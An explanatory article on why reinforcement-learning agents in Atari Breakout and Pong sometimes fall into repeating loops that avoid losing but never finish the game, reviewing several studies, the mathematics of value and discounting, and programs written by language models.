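# Trained game agents that avoid losing but never finish the game

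## What stalling is and how game agents are trained

Agents that learn to play games by trial and error sometimes settle into a repeating pattern of play that keeps them from losing but never finishes the game. The clearest case is in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall of bricks. In *Toybox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) launched the ball vertically and sometimes saw a trained agent keep returning it from the exact centre of the paddle without making further progress.

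### Breakout and Pong

Most research uses the version of Breakout that Atari released in 1978 for its 2600 home console. Six rows of bricks stand near the top of the screen, and a paddle slides along the bottom. The player presses a button to serve the ball, then moves the paddle left and right to bounce it back up. Each brick disappears when the ball hits it. If the ball gets past the paddle, the player serves another, up to five in a game.

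According to Atari's instructions, red and orange bricks are worth 7 points each, yellow and green 4, and aqua and blue 1, for a total of 432 points per wall. Clearing the first wall brings up a second, and a player who clears both wins with the maximum score of 864.

So every point comes from a brick. Returning the ball earns no points, missing it loses one of the five balls but no points, and there is no bonus for winning, since 864 is just twice 432. The basic game has no time limit, so a player who keeps the ball in the air without hitting bricks can go on indefinitely at the same score.

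Pong, from 1972, is the older and simpler game, a version of table tennis with two paddles and a ball. In the version that researchers give to agents, the agent moves the right paddle and the computer moves the left, according to the *Pong* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains much of the open-source software used to train game agents. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own, so its score can go down, unlike in Breakout. A long rally leaves the score unchanged, which may be better for a weak player than losing the point.

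In Pong and in Breakout, which Atari developed from it, the player can aim by choosing where on the paddle the ball lands. Allan Alcorn, who built the original Pong, divided the paddle into eight segments, with the middle ones sending the ball straight back and the outer ones sending it off at an angle. He also left in a circuit defect that kept the paddles from reaching the top of the screen, partly because he imagined that two skilled players could otherwise play for ever. In the two-player edition for agents, a player who holds the ball for more than two seconds without serving loses a point, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page. This rule is meant to stop one side from stalling the game.

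### How an agent learns from reward

Nearly all of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning methods. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. At each step, the agent receives the current state of its environment, here the game, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. During training, the agent plays a very large number of steps (50 million for the better of the two agents that Foley and colleagues tested) while an algorithm adjusts the network to collect more reward.

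The agent is not given the rules of the game, and any information it gets about winning comes from the reward. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how this usually works for Atari games. The agent sees the screen, generally as a stack of the last few images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The reward is the change in the score since the previous step. The game runs at 60 images a second and the agent typically holds each action for four of them, so it makes about 15 decisions a second. Many researchers also keep only the sign of the reward. A 7-point brick and a 1-point brick then both count as +1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

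An episode is one play of the game, from start to game over. Researchers often add a time cap, which ends the episode even if the game isn't over. Foley and colleagues gave their agent a single ball and the equivalent of four minutes in each trial. Some researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses a ball, hoping it will learn sooner to avoid losing one. Machado and colleagues recommend against this because it relies on knowledge of the particular game and its benefit is doubtful.

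What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later ones weighted less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weighting. Writing r₀ for the reward at the first step, r₁ for the next and so on, the return from the start of an episode is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the sum runs to the last step. Take a Breakout episode squeezed into six steps. The ball breaks a blue brick at the second step, for 1 point, and a yellow one at the fifth, for 4 points, and the agent loses its last ball at the sixth. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, 4, 0. With γ = 0.9 the return is

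G = 0.9 × 1 + 0.9⁴ × 4 = 0.9 + 2.62 = 3.52

although the score on the screen is 5. If the yellow brick had fallen two steps later, the return would have been 3.03. If the agent had broken the blue brick and then kept the ball bouncing without hitting anything, it would have been 0.9, however long the bouncing lasted.

In practice γ is much closer to 1. Murphy gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by getting the reward sooner. He also interprets discounting as if the game had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. An agent with γ = 0.99 is in effect planning for about 100 more steps, which at 15 decisions a second is less than seven seconds of Breakout.

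Machado and colleagues observe that discounting discourages agents from putting off scoring. This effect alone should discourage stalling too, since every second without a brick makes the next brick worth less. But discounting also shrinks distant rewards to almost nothing. A brick that would fall a minute from now is 900 steps away, so its reward is multiplied by 0.99 to the power 900, or roughly 0.0001.

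Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the average return the agent would get if it started there and followed its policy. This is how a Breakout agent learns to avoid missing the ball even though a miss carries no penalty. Once the last ball is gone, the agent can earn no more reward, so the value is 0, while a state with the ball in play and bricks within reach has a positive value. Survival has value only because it lets the agent hit more bricks, so a state from which the agent will keep the ball in play forever without hitting another brick also has a value of 0.

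The estimates depend on what the agent has tried. If it always took the action that currently looked best, it might never discover a better one, so training includes some exploration, in which the agent picks actions partly at random. In a simple scheme, the agent acts at random with a small fixed probability at each step. In others, the policy assigns probabilities to the actions and the agent draws from them. Either way, an agent that has never sent a vertical ball off to the side has had no chance to learn what happens when it does.

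### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers usually run these experiments in the Arcade Learning Environment, the field's standard test bed, which uses an emulator to offer dozens of Atari 2600 games in a common format. The original console had no source of random numbers, and the emulated games are, with few exceptions, deterministic. This matters for repetition because the same action in the same state always produces the same next state.

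Machado and colleagues showed how much an agent can gain from determinism. They tested the Brute, an algorithm that records the sequences of actions it has tried and mostly repeats the best one so far. At Space Invaders it averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, a deep learning agent. Then they made the emulator repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one a quarter of the time. The Brute dropped to 148 points and DQN scored 687. A high score in a deterministic game may therefore reflect a memorised routine that fails under a slight disturbance. A loop in such a game can also repeat exactly, because nothing from outside interrupts it.

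Current versions of the software can add this kind of randomness. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the newest Atari environments have a 25% chance of repeating an action by default, but an older set that remains the most popular has no such randomness. Results on looping are hard to compare without knowing which set the researchers used.

### What counts as a stall

A stall, as the word is used here, is play that meets three conditions at once:

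- The agent keeps avoiding loss.
- The same situations recur.
- The agent makes no progress, although it could still complete the game.

The Breakout agent fits the definition. It never misses the ball, and the ball and paddle keep returning to the same positions in front of the same bricks, even though the ball could reach remaining bricks if the agent struck it nearer the edge of the paddle. Situations count as "the same" if they match in everything that matters for play, because a game may keep a hidden counter that never repeats. Progress means a step towards completing the game, which is breaking a brick in Breakout and winning a point in Pong.

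Play counts as stalling only if the game can still be completed. In the 1976 arcade version of Breakout, no new bricks appear after the second wall is cleared, and the ball bounces around an empty screen until someone restarts the machine. A player who keeps returning the ball at that point may look like they are stalling, but they aren't, because there is nothing left to finish.

Slow play does not count as stalling because it does not meet the recurrence condition. Foley and colleagues left a single brick standing and timed how long their agents took to hit it. The median was around 400 steps for some brick positions, compared with 20 for the easiest. The agents aimed poorly, but the ball took different routes and eventually hit the brick.

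In an environment-made loop, nothing the agent does can end the repetition. The same researchers created one by launching the ball exactly sideways. Because the game has no gravity, the ball bounced between the side walls forever without touching the bricks or the paddle, and the score stayed at zero.

A stall is different from a loop in which the agent keeps collecting rewards. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by "getting stuck" in a cycle of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the main goal. Such an agent does well by the measure it was trained on. The stalled Breakout agent earns no reward from its loop, which makes its behaviour harder to explain.

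An agent that never presses the fire button in Breakout is a borderline case of stalling, since the fault looks like the environment's. The game does not begin until the player presses fire, and it waits for another press after each lost ball. Until then, according to the Farama Foundation, the screen does not change, no reward arrives and the episode never ends. The agent still meets the definition above, because it cannot lose, stays in the same situation and makes no progress towards a goal it could still reach. Fire is one of its four actions, as the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page lists them, and one press would start the game.

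An agent rewarded for breaking bricks in Breakout might still stop breaking them. Stalling may give an agent a better score. In Pong, for example, a rally that never ends scores 0, which is better than losing the point. Finishing may also be worth no more to the agent than carrying on, because no reward is left to collect or the remaining reward is too far off to count. Or the agent may never have learned to finish, even though finishing would have earned it more. Further training could make the stalling more persistent if the reward causes it, but better training should remove it if the agent hasn't learned to finish.

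## Three studies that saw agents stall in Breakout

Between 2016 and 2018, three research groups described Breakout agents that kept the ball in play but stopped breaking bricks. All three were studying something else and gave the stall only a few sentences, so the reliability of those descriptions depends on the experiments behind them.

### A map of one DQN agent's play

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied what a DQN agent had learned about the games it played. DQN's network estimates the return that would follow each available action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers let a trained agent play Breakout and recorded 120,000 game states in order, which is a little over two hours of play at 15 decisions a second. For each state they kept the screen image and the activity of the 512 units in the network's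 last hidden layer, from which the network computes its estimates.

They then ran t-SNE on the recorded activity. This algorithm turns long lists of numbers into points on a map and puts similar lists close together, so two game states appear near each other if the network responds to them similarly. The researchers looked for patterns by colouring the points according to features such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks and the time at which the agent reached the state.

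Much of the agent's play was competent. It began by digging through the left side of the wall until it had opened a tunnel. Then, for as long as it could, it kept the ball above the bricks, where the ball bounces off the ceiling and breaks many bricks quickly. The network's value estimates rose as the tunnel neared completion and peaked when it opened.

Zahavy and colleagues saw the stall when they coloured the map by time. The agent kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, where the ball bounced around without hitting any of them, in what the researchers call "a fixed reflection pattern". They concluded that the agent was stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a quite different policy would do better.

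This is good evidence of a stall, since the agent's play met all three conditions. But the paper covers the observation in only two sentences and an appendix figure with examples of the repeated screens. The researchers do not report how many of the 120,000 states belonged to loops, how long a loop lasted or what ended it. They also inferred the local optimum from watching the agent. To confirm it, they would have had to test various small changes to the policy and show that none helped.

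Zahavy and colleagues discuss another weakness that could be mistaken for a stall if only scores are reported. The best agents of the time scored around 450 points, or roughly one wall. The researchers suspected that these agents did badly on the second wall because their networks had come to rely on the score digits at the top of the screen, which are the only thing that distinguishes a fresh second wall from the first. As evidence, they found that the digits were among the pixels that most affected the network's value estimate. An agent with this problem would lose its remaining balls on the second wall, whereas a stalled agent would keep its ball and run out of time, but both could average 450 points.

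### Is the maximum 896 or 864?

Zahavy and colleagues give Breakout's highest possible score as 896, from two walls worth 448 points each. Foley and colleagues count 432 points per wall, which makes 864. The figures belong to different machines. In the conference version of their paper, Zahavy and colleagues include a link to the manual for the arcade game. According to that manual, which Atari wrote for the owners of the machines, the arcade wall has eight rows of 14 bricks, with two rows each at 1, 3, 5 and 7 points:

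14 × 2 × (1 + 3 + 5 + 7) = 448

The agents played the home version of Breakout. Each column has six bricks worth a total of 7 + 7 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 24 points, so a 432-point wall has 18 columns and 108 bricks.

Experiments support the lower figure. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019), a study of how agents direct their attention, tested each trained model in 8,192 evaluation games. No game passed 864 points, because the bricks come back only once. The researchers got round the limit by changing the score in the emulator's memory from 864 to 432, and the game then supplied another wall. Two newer papers, *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) and *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026), also give 864, which is the right maximum for all the agents discussed here.

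### Two A3C policies, one trained to protect its lives

In *A Human Mixed Strategy Approach to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Nahavandi and Nguyen (2018) tried to raise the scores of A3C, an algorithm that trains one network on several copies of the game at once. They based their idea on how they thought people play Breakout. While the wall is full, a player can watch only the ball, since almost any return will hit a brick. When few bricks are left, the player also has to think about where those bricks are.

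The researchers trained two policies for 70 million steps each. The standard policy saw the last four images in greyscale and learned from the ordinary reward. They trained the other, which they describe as a "life safeguard", the same way, except that they deducted a point for every ball it missed and blacked out parts of the screen before the network saw it. Both policies had a discount factor of 0.99 and a time cap of 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes of play. The game never repeated an action at random.

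The safeguard policy reached 800 points more easily during training than the standard one. An agent with 800 points has cleared the first wall and most of the second. Both policies sometimes fell into what Nguyen and colleagues call "local stuck", in which play enters an infinite loop, but the safeguard policy did so more often. In their example, the paddle moves back and forth between two positions while the ball travels round a closed path. The researchers attribute the loops to a lack of exploration during training.

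The safeguard policy could score better and still stall more because a stalled agent loses out only on the points for the bricks it has yet to hit. An agent that stalls near the end of the second wall still has a very good score. An agent that rarely misses also reaches the last few bricks more often, and a return is least likely to hit anything when so few remain. Some of the difference in stalling between the two policies may therefore come from the safeguard policy having more opportunities to get stuck. A fair comparison would look only at games in which each policy had reached the same number of remaining bricks, and the paper does not make one.

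The paper also leaves unclear what the network could see. The researchers write that they "blacken all immutable objects" but do not list them. The side walls and ceiling never change, so the mask presumably covered them. Bricks are harder to classify because they stay in one place but disappear when the ball hits them. The researchers add that the safeguard policy focuses only on the ball and keeps catching it "regardless of the presence or absence of bricks", which suggests the mask covered the bricks too.

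If the mask hid the bricks, the network had no information about where the last ones were, so the agent's failure to aim at them is not surprising. If the bricks were visible, the agent had the information it needed, but training did not teach it to use it. Hidden bricks cannot explain every case, because the standard policy saw the full screen and still sometimes got stuck.

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the mask and the penalty together, so even with the mask fully described, their experiment could not show which change caused the extra stalling. To separate the effects, they would have needed two more policies, one with only the mask and one with only the penalty.

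The researchers published a video of the loop but no count of how often it happened. The closest measurement is average episode length, which was greatest for the safeguard policy alone and fell when they mixed in the standard policy. However, long episodes could come from an agent that stalls or from one that is good at keeping its lives. The samples were also small. Each saved version of a policy played for 120,000 steps, which is only 12 episodes if every one lasts until the time cap.

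### Testing agents on edited games

Foley and colleagues had more control over the game than the other two groups. Their software, ToyBox, is a rewritten version of Breakout that a researcher can stop, edit and restart. This let them test an agent in situations they chose, such as a screen with one brick left.

They trained two agents with PPO2, a version of proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. In ordinary games, the agent trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86), and the agent trained for 50 million steps averaged 777 (standard deviation 154). This means the shorter-trained agent usually cleared most of one wall, and the longer-trained one usually got well into the second.

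Both agents chose their actions partly at random, so the researchers ran 30 trials of each condition. Each trial had only one wall, and the agent failed if it lost its ball or used up its four minutes. A failure could therefore mean either that the agent stalled or that it missed the ball.

In the single-brick test, the median times of 20 to 400 steps equal roughly 1 to 27 seconds of play. With more training, many more positions became easy, but the hardest ones took as long as before. The left and right halves of the wall did not look alike, though the researchers had expected them to because the game is symmetrical. They suggest that the slow positions may seldom have been the last brick during training, or that the agent may have memorised a sequence of actions. It may also have learned only to survive, without aiming at anything.

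An agent that has learned only to survive should stall sometimes. The test could easily have missed this, because the results are medians. If the agent hit the same brick within 20 steps in 16 of 30 trials and bounced the ball until time ran out in the other 14, the median would still be at most 20 steps. A count of the trials that ran out of time would have been more useful, and the researchers must have had the data for it.

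Foley and colleagues also tested whether agents dig tunnels deliberately, as earlier researchers had suggested good agents do. They removed all but one brick from a column and measured how long the agents took to hit the last one, repeating the test for every brick in the wall. An agent that understood the value of a tunnel should have aimed for the remaining brick wherever it was. Instead, the agents sent the ball to their usual places. The shorter-trained agent favoured the right side of the screen, and the longer-trained one favoured the central column. The median times to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps.

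The tunnel result is more relevant to stalling than its purpose suggests. An agent that sends the ball to the same few places regardless of which bricks remain will do well while there are bricks in those places, but may struggle once they are gone. The result also casts some doubt on how Zahavy and colleagues interpreted their DQN agent's tunnel on the left, because an agent that habitually hits the ball to the left would dig there too. However, the agents learned by different algorithms, so what holds for PPO2 may not hold for DQN.

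The researchers saw the stall while testing launch angles. They served the ball in directions all round the circle to see whether the agents could handle angles they might never have encountered. A 2019 follow-up paper by Foley and colleagues gives the spacing as 5 degrees, which makes 72 directions. The agents generally did well, although scores varied a lot from trial to trial. The longer-trained agent cleared the whole wall at least once from every angle except the horizontal.

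However, the agent's average score was lower for near-vertical launches, and when the researchers watched those trials, they saw it repeatedly returning the ball straight up. The agent also cleared the wall at least once from the same launches, so a vertical ball did not always lead to a stall. Whether the agent reached the bricks depended on chance differences between trials.

The stall appeared in the agent with more training and a much better score, so the extra training had not removed it. This doesn't show that training caused the stall, because there was only one agent at each level of training, and agents that differ only in their random seed can turn out very differently. In the follow-up, Foley and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms. One Breakout agent averaged less than 2 points in every trial, although it differed from nine others only in its random seed.

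It is also unclear how often an agent would meet a perfectly vertical ball in a normal game. Foley and colleagues suspect that the original Atari program may not allow every angle. This could not happen on the arcade machine, where, according to Atari's manual, the ball leaves the paddle in one of four directions and never moves at right angles to the paddle, the bricks or the edges of the screen. The best-known picture of a stall thus comes from a rewritten game and a serve that researchers chose. The loops in the other two studies arose in ordinary play, and the one that Nguyen and colleagues describe did not need a vertical ball, since the paddle had to move to keep it going.

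### The ball that no paddle can reach

The same test included the sideways launch, the environment-made loop in which neither agent could score.

A perfect player would also have scored zero here, so the result should not count against the agents. It looks a lot like the vertical stall because the agent does not lose, the situation repeats, no bricks break, and the trial ends at the time cap.

When researchers can't tell from a game's rules which kind of loop an agent is in, the scores provide a hint. The longer-trained agent escaped the near-vertical launches in at least one of its 30 trials, while neither agent ever scored from a horizontal launch. Thirty failures don't prove that escape is impossible, because an agent could also fail every time through lack of skill, but in this case the physics of the game settles the question.

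### What nobody counted

The three studies came from different research groups and used three learning algorithms and two versions of the software, so a single programming error or odd training method is unlikely to explain all three results. They show that trained Breakout agents can stall, even with a high score.

The three studies give little evidence of how common stalling is, because none of the researchers reports the share of games that ended in a stall. Nguyen and colleagues say only that one policy got stuck less often than another, and Foley and colleagues say only that it happened "sometimes". The evidence also comes from very few agents: one DQN agent, two A3C policies and two PPO2 agents, only one of which the researchers describe as stalling. The 2019 follow-up adds little because it repeats the observation for a single agent with the same algorithm and the same amount of training.

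No one said how many repetitions make a loop, either. This matters because a ball can retrace its path a few times and then escape, especially when the agent picks its actions partly at random. An agent that escapes after ten seconds has wasted some time, while one that is still looping at the time cap has wasted the rest of the game. Counting both as stalls would give a much higher rate than counting only the second kind.

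Some of the missing figures would not have been hard to get. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* plots the length of every completed evaluation game against its score. A very long game with an unremarkable score would be a good candidate for a stall, which someone could check by watching the recording. The paper uses these plots only to compare how well different networks play.

### Newer tests of Breakout agents

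These agents date from the early years of deep reinforcement learning, and later ones play better. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* lists a score of 790 for Agent57 and scores from 576 to 864 for Never Give Up, two agents from 2020 with added mechanisms for exploration. An agent that scores 864 has hit every brick, so its game did not end in a stall. The score of 790 doesn't show what happened to the remaining bricks.

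The closest recent work examines whether agents pay attention to the bricks. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and measured how much each part of the screen influenced the network. By the end of training, bricks accounted for about 60% of the influence in DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but only about 20% in PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C). When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores fell almost to zero at times, while the PPO and A2C agents played on as before.

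This fits what Foley and colleagues saw in their tunnel test, where PPO2 agents hit the ball to the same places whatever bricks were left. But taking little notice of the bricks may not explain all stalling, because DQN agents rely heavily on the bricks, and the one that Zahavy and colleagues studied stalled too. The colour test is not conclusive for PPO either, since an agent might use the positions of the bricks without depending on their colour.

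In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built more than 224 variations of Atari games for testing agents, most of them simpler than the originals. Agents trained on 200 million images of the normal game usually scored worse on the variations, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents had learned shortcuts. In Pong, for instance, agents had learned to judge the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, and they played worse when the opponent stood still.

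The latest software of this kind is *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, October 2026), which rewrites more than 45 Atari games, including Breakout, to run on graphics processors. A PPO agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour, twice as many steps as the better ToyBox agent had, and the software gives direct access to the position and speed of objects such as the ball. Researchers could now repeat the launch-angle test with hundreds of agents and count how many got stuck. So far, Delfosse and colleagues have used the software to measure how much an agent's score changes when the game is modified. Beylier and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues also rely on scores, but a low score does not show whether the agent missed the ball or kept returning it until time ran out.

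## How a loop forms and why training leaves it in place

In a deterministic game with a finite number of states, an agent that never loses must eventually either finish or repeat a state. It is harder to explain why more training does not remove the loop, since the agent earns nothing while looping.

### An agent that never loses must finish or repeat

Suppose a game has no random events and no time cap, and the agent's policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same state. The state includes everything that affects what happens next: the ball, the paddle, the remaining bricks and balls, any hidden counters, and the recent images the agent uses to choose its action.

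1. The number of possible states is finite. The Atari 2600 has 1,024 bits of memory, as Foley and colleagues note, which can hold at most 2¹⁰²⁴ different patterns. The processor and the agent's stored images add to the total, but they are finite too.
2. Call the number of states N. If the game is still going after N steps, the agent has passed through N + 1 states, counting the one it started in. It must therefore have been in some state twice.
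3. On the second visit the agent takes the same action as on the first, and the game responds in the same way. The next state is then the same as well, and so is the one after that.
4. Everything that happened between the two visits therefore repeats for ever.

In Breakout, such a cycle cannot contain any reward. Breaking a brick raises the score, which never goes down, so the game cannot return to an earlier state. Losing a ball is also permanent. A deterministic agent in a deterministic game of Breakout therefore either loses its last ball, clears the second wall, or enters a loop in which it neither breaks bricks nor loses balls. If the agent gets better at returning the ball but not at clearing the wall, it loses less often and more of its games must end in a loop.

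According to *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023), the ball's speed in Atari Breakout depends on how many times it has bounced, which the screen does not show. Two identical screens can therefore lead to different play. The proof still works because hidden counters like this one are part of the state, and a counter of limited size must eventually stop or start again.

The proof's limit on how soon the loop must begin is too large to be useful, since 2¹⁰²⁴ has 309 digits. Real loops start much earlier because so little changes between one brick and the next. Suppose the ball moves at a constant speed, no brick falls, and the paddle responds only to the ball. The rest of the play then depends on where the ball leaves the paddle and at what angle. With 144 positions across the screen and four angles, there are 576 combinations, so the ball must start retracing its path within 576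 returns. If each return led to an effectively random combination, the first repeat would come after about 30 returns on average, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

### A vertical ball and an empty column

The simplest loop is the one Foley and colleagues saw. Suppose the ball is moving straight up the middle of the screen, with the paddle directly below it. The bricks in the ball's column are gone, but others remain on either side.

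The ball passes through the gap, bounces off the ceiling and comes straight back down. The agent leaves the paddle where it is, since the ball will land on it anyway. The ball hits the centre of the paddle and goes straight up again. Everything is now as it was at the start, so the agent does the same again. If the ball takes 40 decisions to go up and 40 to come down, the loop lasts a little over five seconds and can repeat 45 times in a four-minute trial.

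Each action in this loop makes sense elsewhere in the game, where staying under a falling ball is usually right. The loop can also continue despite small errors. If the paddle has a middle zone that sends the ball straight back, as Alcorn's Pong paddle did, the agent can be slightly off centre without changing the ball's path.

How the agent can escape the loop depends on the rules. In most versions, it has to hit the ball further from the centre of the paddle. The conference volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a Breakout clone in which a resting paddle reflects the ball as a wall would, wherever the ball lands, while a moving paddle changes the angle by 5 degrees. In that clone, an agent that stands still under a vertical ball can never end the loop.

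Longer loops work the same way. In the two-position loop that Nguyen and colleagues filmed, each return sends the ball to a spot that makes the paddle move back to the other position.

### Why random choices may not break the loop

Many agents choose their actions at random according to a set of probabilities, so the proof does not apply to them directly. If escape from the loop is possible and every action has some chance of being chosen, such an agent will eventually get out, but it may take a very long time.

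Suppose the agent in the example stays still with probability 0.999 at each decision, and a stray move helps only at the last decision before the ball lands, because the agent would correct an earlier one. The chance of escape is then at most 1 in 1,000 per loop, or about 4% over a four-minute trial. If the paddle needs two stray moves in the same direction to get far enough off centre, the chance falls to at most 1 in a million per loop, and the average wait is at least 62 days of continuous play. An agent that strayed one time in ten could escape in about a minute if one stray move were enough. Such moderate randomness would fit the ToyBox results, in which the same agent escaped from near-vertical launches in some trials and not in others.

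Trained policies can be almost deterministic. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained a network to play MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Kundu rewarded rightward progress at every step, and the resulting policy always pushed right and never reached the flag in 1,024 episodes. Its mean entropy was 0.004. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is 0 when the policy always picks the same action and 1.099 when it chooses equally among three. At 0.004, the policy would pick a different action about once in 2,000 steps, and an episode lasts only 200. Kundu tested the policy by taking its most probable action every time, but sampling from its probabilities would have changed very little.

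More randomness might not have helped. Under the ordinary reward, Kundu's trained MountainCar policy chose almost equally among the three actions (entropy 1.097) and also never reached the flag. The car needs a long series of well-timed pushes, which random choice almost never produces. A stalled Breakout agent needs only one or two moves, but at the right moment.

When the ball is about to land, a stray move often loses it, so the training algorithm makes stray moves less likely. The network then applies what it learned to the vertical ball, even though the agent needs a stray move there to break the loop.

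### A loop without reward has a value of zero

One might expect the agent to learn from the lack of reward that something is wrong. The mathematics of value shows why it doesn't. The value V of a state, the return the agent can expect from it, equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. In a loop of n steps without reward, every reward is 0, so for the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

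V(s₀) = γV(s₁) = γ²V(s₂) = … = γⁿV(sₙ)

After n steps the agent is back where it began, so sₙ is the same state as s₀. That gives

V = γⁿV

Since γ is below 1, γⁿ is too, so the only solution is V = 0. The same holds for every state in the loop.

The algorithm changes the network when the reward plus the value of the next state differs from what the network predicted. If the network predicts 0 for every state in the loop and the agent receives 0, the two match, so nothing penalizes the loop and the network doesn't change. Staying still and making a small move that changes nothing both lead to 0, so the algorithm doesn't favor either.

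The network's estimate is often too high at first, because a ball in play with bricks on the screen has usually led to points. Suppose the network gives every state in the loop the same value V. Each update then moves the estimate towards γV, which is 1% lower than V if γ is 0.99. The estimate slowly sinks towards zero, but the agent doesn't learn from this which other action would have been better.

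Zahavy and colleagues explain that DQN's updates use the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. If the estimates for the usual actions fall while the estimate for an untried action stays high, the agent will switch to the untried action and may escape the loop by luck. But one network produces all the estimates, so they may well fall together.

The position has a value of zero under the stalling policy. Its value is higher for a player who can aim, but the agent can learn this only from games in which it hits the next brick.

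### The next brick is far away and the board is unfamiliar

Suppose the agent can leave the loop and hit a brick 400 decisions later, which is about the median time that Foley and colleagues measured for the hardest positions. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at that distance counts as

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

The agent will prefer leaving the loop only if its network can distinguish a value of 0.018 from 0. Earlier in the game, an agent that breaks a brick every 20 decisions has an expected return of about 4.5. The same network therefore has to cover values from 0 to at least 4.5, and its errors can easily be larger than the gain from leaving, which is only 0.4% of that range. Zahavy and colleagues found that their networks gave wrong values even to the opening states of a game, which the agent sees every time it plays.

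The agent also loses very little by waiting. If it goes round an 80-step loop once more before leaving, the brick's value drops by 0.01, from 0.018 to 0.008, and the agent faces the same choice on the next round.

A higher discount factor would give the distant brick more weight. With γ = 0.999, a reward 400 decisions away keeps 0.67 of its full value. But the loop is worth zero for every γ below 1, so the agent would still have to reach the brick at least occasionally to learn that leaving is worthwhile.

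The agent gets little practice at hitting the last bricks, because it sees a nearly empty wall only in games it has played well. Kundu trained a PPO agent on Breakout for 10 million steps, and it averaged 27.5 points out of a possible 864. An agent at that level hardly ever reaches the end of the first wall.

The last three bricks of a 108-brick wall can be left in 204,156 different layouts, so an agent will rarely meet the same one twice. What it learns from one layout helps with the next only if the network has learned a general connection between a brick's position and the angle of the return.

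If the agent stalls during training, it collects many steps from late in the game, but the steps repeat. An agent that makes 8,000 decisions in an 80-step loop sees the same 80 states 100 times each and never receives a reward.

### Returning the ball and aiming it

In Breakout, the agent must return the ball by getting the paddle under it, and aim it towards a brick by choosing which part of the paddle the ball hits. Aiming hardly matters until few bricks are left, so the agent gets a lot of practice at returning the ball without having to aim.

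The skills can also conflict. Hitting the ball near the paddle's edge can send it off at a steeper angle, but a small error will then lose the ball.

Foley and colleagues suggested that their agents might have memorised a sequence of actions or learned only to survive. Their launch-angle test makes a single memorised sequence unlikely, because an agent repeating the same actions every time could not have returned balls from so many directions. The agents could still have memorised a separate sequence for each familiar situation.

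Two changes to a stalled game would help decide between these explanations. A researcher could save the game in the middle of a loop and move the ball a few pixels sideways. The researcher could then go back to the saved game and move the last brick instead, leaving the ball and paddle alone. Each time, the measurement would be where on the paddle the ball lands next. The explanations predict different results:

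| What the agent has learned | After moving the ball | After moving the last brick |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised sequence of actions | The paddle moves as before and may miss | The ball lands on the same part of the paddle |
| Returning without aiming | The paddle follows the ball | The ball lands on the same part of the paddle |
| Aiming, but badly | The paddle follows the ball | The ball lands on a different part of the paddle |

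The researcher would have to repeat each change many times.

Foley and colleagues' tunnel test resembles the second change. Its results favour the explanation that the agents return the ball without aiming, since they sent it to their usual places whatever bricks were left. But the researchers measured how long the brick lasted, not where the ball met the paddle, and most of the wall was still standing during the test.

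Neither change would show whether the agent fails to aim because it lacks practice. To test that, a researcher could train another agent that starts some of its games with only a few bricks left. If it learned to aim and an agent with ordinary training did not, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

### Breakout programs written by language models

It is hard to tell from a neural network's behaviour whether it is aiming the ball. In several recent studies, language models have written Breakout policies as rules that researchers can read, which makes the question easier to answer.

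Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write the weights of a Breakout network without training or testing it. All five attempts produced a network that moves the paddle towards the ball's horizontal position and ignores the bricks. The networks averaged between 24.5 and 51.2 points over 100 games each, about as well as or better than the PPO agent after 10 million training steps. An agent can therefore match the early results of training just by following the ball.

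One of the five networks left 21 of its 100 games unfinished at the time cap of 27,000 steps. Kundu thinks the most likely reason is that the network failed to serve a new ball after losing one, but did not check. If so, these games were the type of stall where the agent never presses fire.

A program that returns the ball more reliably can get much further before it stalls. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write a Breakout program and keep improving it. An early version worked out where the ball would land, moved the paddle there and scored 99. A later one scored 387, or 90% of the points in the first wall, then kept returning the ball along a repeating route that hit no more bricks. The program used no neural network, so a failure of training cannot explain the stall. Returning the ball reliably but with too little variation was enough to cause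 it.

Codex examined a video of the game and the last few dozen steps before the end, and concluded that it needed to disturb the ball's path. It added a rule that shifts the paddle away from the predicted landing point after a long time without reward. The shift alternates between right and left, and between full and half distance. With this rule, the program scored 507.

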